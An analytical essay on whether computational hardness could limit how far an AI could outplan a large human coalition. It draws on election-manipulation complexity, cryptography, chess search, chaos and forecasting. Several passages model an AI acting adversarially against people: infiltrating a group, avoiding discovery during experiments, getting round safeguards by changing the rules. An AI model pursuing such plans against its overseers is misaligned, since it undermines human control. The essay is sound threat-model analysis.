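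Whether a group of strategic voters can succeed in manipulating an election depends mainly on its size. Xia and Conitzer proved that, under a wide range of voting rules and assumptions about the votes, the critical size grows like √*n* for *n* voters. In large elections, groups that grow more slowly than √*n* almost always fail, and groups that grow faster almost always succeed. For a million voters, √*n* is 1,000.

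In Walsh's experiments with single transferable vote (STV), a group of about √*n* people who all cast the same ballot could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time. Larger groups also needed less computation. He didn't test groups whose members cast different ballots. His earlier paper, *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009), left open whether manipulation by a coalition is hard in practice.

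### What the manipulator has to know

Most of these results assume that the manipulator knows all the other ballots. Bartholdi and colleagues defended this as the cautious assumption for protecting elections, because a rule that resists a fully informed voter should also resist less informed ones. Real voters have only polls and guesses, so they may lack the information to manipulate an election even when the computation is easy.

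Uncertainty can also make the computation harder. When each person votes for one candidate, a voter who knows the other votes can easily tell whether switching would help. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that if the voter knows only parts of the others' rankings and has to weigh every way of completing them, the problem becomes #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. It becomes easy again if the voter asks something simpler, such as whether their candidate wins in at least one possible case.

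Strategic voting can be computationally harder still in elections with several stages. *The Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Primary Elections* (2026) shows that finding a best response in a primary is NP-complete, and that adding stages in sequence makes strategic reasoning PSPACE-complete. These results, like those from 1989, cover only the worst case.

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit tested how well neural networks can learn to manipulate elections with limited information. According to *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), they trained more than 100,000 networks on elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks learned to manipulate Borda fairly easily but had much more trouble with instant runoff, which is STV for a single winner.

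This resistance can't come from the size of the search, since six candidates have only 720 rankings. STV may offer fewer opportunities for strategic voting, or make them harder to recognise without seeing the other ballots. *Strategic voting and nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2011) also found STV the least vulnerable to strategic voting of eight rules compared in computer simulations.

### Why codes are different

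Bartholdi and colleagues compared their proposal to cryptography, where honest use should be easy and abuse difficult. They acknowledged that they had proved hardness only in the worst case and would have liked a rule that was dependably hard to abuse.

Cryptographers get closer to that goal because they choose the problem an attacker has to solve. To create a key for RSA, a widely used code, a program picks two large prime numbers at random and publishes their product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it is easy only for someone who knows the primes. RSA is secure only if finding the primes is infeasible for almost every such product. Nobody has proved that it is, and a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough to show it.

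The organisers of an election choose the voting rule, but the voters' preferences determine how hard the election is to manipulate. Conitzer and Sandholm mention that organisers could make manipulation hard in every election by counting a ballot only if it contains the solution to a difficult factoring problem. Honest voters would then have to solve the problem too, whereas in cryptography the owner of the key already knows the secret primes and doesn't need to factor anything.

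An attacker also gains little from a nearly correct cryptographic key, whereas the Borda group could make up for its imperfect plan by recruiting one more person. Hardness is therefore likely to protect people only if the problems their opponent faces in practice are usually hard and approximate solutions are of little use. The defenders also need a way to avoid solving the same hard problems themselves.

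Open-ended conflict differs from voting in ways that could help either side. A manipulator who knows the other ballots can test a dishonest ballot by running the count, and most of the models assume that the other voters don't react. A planner in a real conflict has no such count, and its opponents can change their plans or make themselves unpredictable, for instance by choosing meeting places from a secret random list. The ease of manipulating typical elections therefore doesn't show that outplanning people is typically easy.

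A voter can only submit a ballot, while a planner may avoid a hard problem by bribing someone, waiting for a better moment or choosing a different conflict. Similarly, someone who steals an encryption key can read the messages without breaking the code. Researchers could generate random ballots or sample real ones to measure how often elections are hard to manipulate, but they have no comparable collection of real conflicts to test.

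## Does hardness cap how far an AI could outplan a large human coalition?

Hardness alone probably doesn't cap how far an AI could outplan a large human coalition. Every planner faces hard problems, but nobody has shown that this would keep a very capable AI close to human performance against a large group. Other limits, such as missing information and opponents who choose at random, may stop a planner sooner, and some of these limits hold no matter how much computing power it has.

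### The case for a cap

Ramez Naam's argument starts with the observation, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. It is hard mainly because electrons influence one another. Describing one electron on a grid with ten points in each of three directions takes 1,000 numbers, but describing ten electrons exactly takes 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰. A trillion times more memory would make room for only four more electrons.

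Naam suspects that designing intelligence is hard in a similar way. He calculates that if the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, an AI with intelligence 2, built by a team with intelligence 1, could design a successor with an intelligence of only √2, or about 1.41, which is 70% of its own. But by the same formula, the team could design only another 1, so it could never have built the AI. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that the AI could copy itself and get a successor that is 100% as intelligent. Naam's second post argues more soundly that gains may shrink when the amount of computing is fixed, but an AI that can buy or take over more computers doesn't have a fixed amount.

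The technologist Nathan Myhrvold argues that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who work on them needn't fear for their jobs. He also names chess and Go as AI's most impressive achievements so far. Yet these games, when generalized to boards of any size, are hard in the same technical sense, and programs now beat everyone at them, so hardness evidently didn't keep people ahead in chess and Go.

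The investment firm Pebblebed makes the boldest claim in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, which describes hard problems as material for "boxes that no intelligence can escape". The firm recommends building safeguards out of such problems, as cryptographers do, and expects AIs to run into many others that nobody built. But in a passage quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Aaronson argues that if P ≠ NP, the limit plausibly applies to human brains as well as computers, so it doesn't tell us how the two compare. This is why he remarks that robots would need only better heuristics than people have.

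*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* is more cautious. It points out that arranging meetings and seating wedding guests are NP-hard, and that people settle for a decent answer. In the post's comments, the author mostly accepts the objections in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and calls complexity "a soft limit in some circumstances".

Those objections address the argument for a cap one step at a time:

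| Step in the argument | Reply |
|---|---|
| Most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse | A planner can approximate, specialise, use randomness or change the task |
| Such tasks are solvable only at small sizes | Some enormous instances are easy |
| The best planner handles only slightly larger tasks than its rivals | Better code, special chips and more machines can widen the difference |
| Slightly larger tasks bring slightly greater rewards | In a contest, a small advantage can decide who wins |
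| Slightly greater rewards matter little in the long run | Advantages accumulate, and an AI can make copies of itself |

One example supporting the second reply is a program that turned a satellite-scheduling problem into 70 million conditions on 20 million variables and solved it in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. The essay illustrates changing the task with warehouse robots. They navigate less well than people, so companies put lines or barcodes on the floor to guide them.

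*Complexity no Bar to AI* claims that any one of its objections is enough to refute the argument. This is true of the argument as written, since each step depends on the one before. But the objections don't show that an AI would gain a lot, and they might not refute a weaker argument, such as that some important parts of a conflict are hard and allow no shortcut.

### What more computing power buys

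A planner that tries every possibility gains very little from a faster computer. The table shows the gain from a million times more computing power.

| What the planner tries exhaustively | What it gains |
|---|---|
| Sequences of moves with 10 options at each step | 6 more steps |
| Sequences of moves with 35 options, roughly the average in chess | about 4 more steps |
| Combinations of choices by people with 2 options each | about 20 more people |
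| Combinations of choices by people with 10 options each | 6 more people |
| Joint strategies for two agents in DecTiger, starting from four steps | less than 1 more step |

Naam's argument is right about planners of this kind. In the last row, going from four steps to five multiplies the number of joint strategies by more than 10¹⁵, so a million times more computing power is far less than the fifth step requires.

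Good chess programs skip replies that couldn't change their choice of move. If a program examines the best moves first, it has to check only about the square root of the number of positions. A million times more computing power then lets it look nearly eight moves further ahead, instead of the four it would gain by searching every position. Better methods can matter much more than better hardware, as when RS-MAA∗ solved DecTiger for 12 steps.

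Planning a few steps further ahead can also give a large advantage. A player who looks ten moves ahead will see a trap that closes on the eighth move, which a player who looks six moves ahead will miss.

Language models show the same diminishing returns when they think for longer. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard* notes that their answers improve steadily only if the amount of thinking grows exponentially, and that a user can afford only a limited number of doublings. A question that costs one cent to answer would cost about $10,000 after 20 doublings.

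New algorithms could in principle break this pattern, but the 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 don't do so at realistic sizes.

### When a small edge decides the outcome

Even if extra computing power makes a planner only slightly better, the slight advantage may be enough to win. Komodo's expected 94% a game against Carlsen becomes 99.8% over a five-game match, at least if every game is a win or a loss. (Many games between strong players are draws.) The same calculation works for smaller advantages:

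| Chance of winning each round | Wins most of 5 rounds | Wins most of 101 rounds | Wins most of 1,001 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 94% | 99.8% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A player with a barely noticeable advantage in each round therefore wins a long contest almost every time. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the everyday examples of a horse that wins a race by a fraction of a second and an investor who can make a fortune by earning one extra percentage point a year.

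However, the table assumes that every round counts equally and that earlier rounds don't affect later ones. People who lose a round may change their approach, as human players did when they learned to beat KataGo with the circular-group trick. A single early loss may also decide the outcome before a small advantage can accumulate.

Many plans also fail if any one step fails. If a plan has 20 such steps, a planner with a 94% chance of success at each step completes it 29% of the time, and one with a 90% chance completes it 12% of the time. The better planner is more than twice as likely to succeed, which supports the claim that advantages compound, but it still usually fails. A coalition might therefore do better by forcing its opponent into plans with many steps than by trying to match its skill at each step.

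### A proof that slower thinkers can do less

Dima and Jamroga (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, compare what players can achieve with different amounts of computing time. They define a general strategy as a program that reads a game's description and everything the player has seen, then returns an action. They prove that for some families of games, a general strategy running in exponential time can win every game, but none running in polynomial time can unless P = NP.

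Their games have two players, a refuter and a verifier. For example, the conditions might be "*x* is true, or *y* is false" and "*x* is false, or *z* is true". The refuter secretly picks one condition. The verifier then goes through the variables in order, calling each one true or false, and wins if one of its calls satisfies the picked condition. In this example, the verifier can always win by calling every variable true.

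In general, the verifier can be sure of winning only if some setting of the variables satisfies all the conditions. With exponential time, it can find that setting by trying every one. If a polynomial-time program could win every winnable game, anyone could solve an NP-complete problem quickly by giving the program a list of conditions and checking whether it won against each possible pick.

This result counts against the third premise of the argument being tested, that a better planner gains little over a worse one. In these games, the better planner wins because the problem is hard; if the setting were easy to find, both players would find it.

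A faster planner has an advantage only at some problem sizes. Forty yes-or-no variables have about a trillion possible settings. A computer testing a billion settings a second would need 18 minutes to check them all, and a person testing one a second would need about 35,000 years. With 100 variables, neither could finish. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 60 variables in the same 18 minutes. A stronger planner has a decisive advantage on problems that it can solve and its opponents can't, but real programs use shortcuts instead of testing every setting, and people have computers too.

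Preparation can also make up for slow thinking. Dima and Jamroga prove that for each individual game in the family, the verifier has a fast winning strategy, which is just a list of calls. Their definition doesn't count the time it takes to find the list. A coalition with years to prepare could work out such lists in advance, at least for the conflicts it expects, and its members could then follow them quickly.

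Some strategies also look harder than they are. In another of Dima and Jamroga's examples, a coffee machine gives Bob sugar only if a certain Fibonacci number is odd. (Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it.) The obvious program takes exponential time, but one that stores its earlier results takes steps proportional to the number's place in the sequence. Bob could do better still by noticing that every third Fibonacci number is even.

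No one can rely on a general test to rule out that an opponent has a fast strategy. Dima and Jamroga prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a player, even one acting alone, has such a strategy that works across an infinite family of games. An algorithm can decide this for one player in a single finite game.

### Limits that may bind first

In the original depot game, the guard can hold the raider to an average of 3/4 a night by choosing posts at random. A raider with unlimited computing power can't do better, because the guard's next choice doesn't exist until the guard tosses the coins. Similarly, if people pick one of 1,000 meeting places with a fair draw and keep the result secret, nobody can guess it more than once in 1,000 tries on average. This protection doesn't depend on whether P equals NP, but it works only while the draw stays secret. It also limits the opponent only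 to the value of the game, which may still be bad for the coalition.

Access to information can matter more than speed in other ways. In Ismail's game, where players choose whether to stop or continue, a person who can read the AI's code finishes ahead of it even when the AI has the most powerful supercomputer available.

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that unpredictability limits long-range planning. They think large systems of many people behave chaotically, so beyond some point even a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They expect AI to be very useful for tasks that people can evaluate soon afterwards, such as designing a bridge or writing software, but to have much less of an advantage at running a company or country for decades.

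Chaos is hard to overcome because small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecast starts with an error of 0.1%, and the error doubles every two days. After 20 days, the error is about 100% and the forecast is useless. Measurements a million times more accurate would extend the useful forecast by only 40 days. A faster computer without better measurements might not extend it at all.

A large group can be predictable even when its individual members aren't. If 1,000 people each toss a coin, nobody can predict any one toss, but the number of heads will be between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time. A planner that needs to know only roughly how many people will resist could use such averages. They become unreliable when people copy each other, as in a panic or an uprising, or when the members of a coalition coordinate.

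A planner may also be able to control what it can't predict. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we can predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict where it will lean in a minute, but can keep it upright by correcting each small movement. A planner that could observe its opponents closely and act often might need only short forecasts.

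Barak and Edelman also use data on Swedish men's scores in army entrance tests. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors scored 1.2 above, although the company heads earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. This is weak evidence about AI, because companies also choose leaders for their experience and contacts, and differences among people may be a poor guide to a system that can read every document a company has ever produced.

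Barak and Edelman's point about who is competing is more persuasive. They compare an AI that pursues long-term plans with people who have AI tools of their own, rather than with unaided people. Such tools could find plans that people then check, since checking is often easier than finding. A seating plan is easy to check, but a claim that a strategy beats every possible reply may have no short proof. Barak and Edelman acknowledge this when they describe a chess sacrifice whose only explanation is an enormous tree of moves. In such cases people would have to trust their tools, and that trust might be misplaced.

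Barak and Edelman also doubt that training can easily produce long-range planners. If each step of a plan has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, a learner rewarded only after 50 steps will get a reward in about 0.5% of attempts. They wrote in the GPT-3 era, when this kind of training had succeeded mainly in games, so their evidence on this point is old. One reader also commented under their essay that an AI needs to find only one long-range plan that works.

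Plans that depend on experiments are also limited by how long the experiments take. If a planner needs 30 trials in a row and each takes two weeks, the series lasts more than a year however fast the planner thinks. It could run some trials at the same time, but only those that don't depend on each other's results. Each trial also risks exposing the planner. If that risk is 2% per trial, the chance of being discovered at least once in 30 trials is about 45%.

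Limits on resources and rules are less dependable, because a planner may be able to change them. The safeguards Pebblebed recommends have this weakness. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the US National Security Agency has got around strong encryption by intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables, exploiting software bugs and obtaining keys by court order. None of these methods requires solving the mathematical problem behind the encryption. Opponents can also change the rules, for instance by disconnecting the planner's machines.

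### Forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the view that it is a potential superintelligence. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. According to *Prospect* magazine, they also expect AI to remain bad at predicting rare and surprising events, such as political revolutions.

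If the predictions are right, computational hardness need not be the reason. An election, for example, may be hard to predict because the voters haven't decided yet. But the predictions still matter, because a planner that could neither foresee what people will do nor persuade them to do otherwise would have trouble outplanning them.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. To falsify the forecasting prediction, a program would have to beat trained teams with tools by a margin that matters, not just beat the average forecaster.

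Measuring such a margin takes many questions. Suppose a program's error score is better than a team's by 0.01 per question on average, and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1. It would take about 400 questions for the advantage to reach two standard errors. Forecasts of rare events are even harder to test. If a revolution has a 1% chance of happening in a given country each year, 100 countries would produce about one a year, and it would take decades to tell a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 2%.

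The prediction about persuasion is also narrower than it may appear. A program that could change people's political opinions or raise more for charity than professional fundraisers would be a powerful persuader. But donors may be glad to give, so this wouldn't show that it could make people act against their own interests. Barak and Edelman are sceptical about manipulation because cleverness helps so little in getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. Dogs and small children are poor evidence about adults, whom swindlers regularly talk out of their savings. The important question is whether a program can do this better than the best human swindlers, and to people who have been warned.

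Neither kind of test involves a coalition working against the program. Forecasting questions usually concern people who aren't trying to fool the forecaster. Persuasion experiments usually approach people one at a time, whereas coalition members can warn each other. Suppose 5% of members would agree to betray the group and another 5% would report the attempt. A planner that approached members one after another would be as likely to be reported first as to recruit an informer first, and after 50 approaches there would be a 92% chance that at least one person had reported it. A program could therefore be very persuasive and still struggle to infiltrate an alert group, although it might not need to if it could win over enough people openly.

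### What a real cap would require

Hardness would limit how far an AI could outplan a coalition only if the problems that arise in typical conflicts are hard. Worst-case theorems don't show that they are, and evidence from elections and random games suggests they aren't, but nobody has a comparable sample of real conflicts. The question is therefore unproven either way, although a coalition can deliberately make some of the problems hard by encrypting its messages.

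For hardness to cap an AI's advantage, approximate solutions would also have to be inadequate, and this part of the case looks weakest. On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. According to Eurasia Review, researchers had proved by that June that no route could be shorter by more than 69 units out of 855,597, or less than 0.01%. Proving that his route was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of 85 years of work by one computer, but a driver could have used the route from the day he found it.

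In a conflict, a plan only has to beat the other side's plan, so it can win while being far from optimal. If a perfect plan would score 100 and the coalition's plan scores 40, an AI whose plan scores 60 wins, even if it provably can't reach 90 efficiently. Approximations fail when a near miss is worthless, as with encryption keys, and may also fail in long plans where small errors build up. In poker, Stratego and Diplomacy, programs using approximations have beaten most or all human opponents, but no program faced a large united group in those games.

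The third requirement is that the coalition escape the hardness that stops the planner. People who can't share what they see also face a NEXP-complete planning problem, while people with reliable communication can plan as one player. Good communication therefore helps the coalition far more than extra members do. If each new member acts independently, a planner that tries every combination has more to consider, but the coalition also has another person to coordinate. If new members only follow orders, they add little to the planner's problem once it can predict or intercept them.

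A coalition could come close to meeting all three requirements in a narrow part of a conflict. Members who share a secret random list can coordinate easily, while an opponent without it must guess, and a nearly right guess doesn't help. The list protects their choice of meeting place, but not their food supply or their willingness to turn up.
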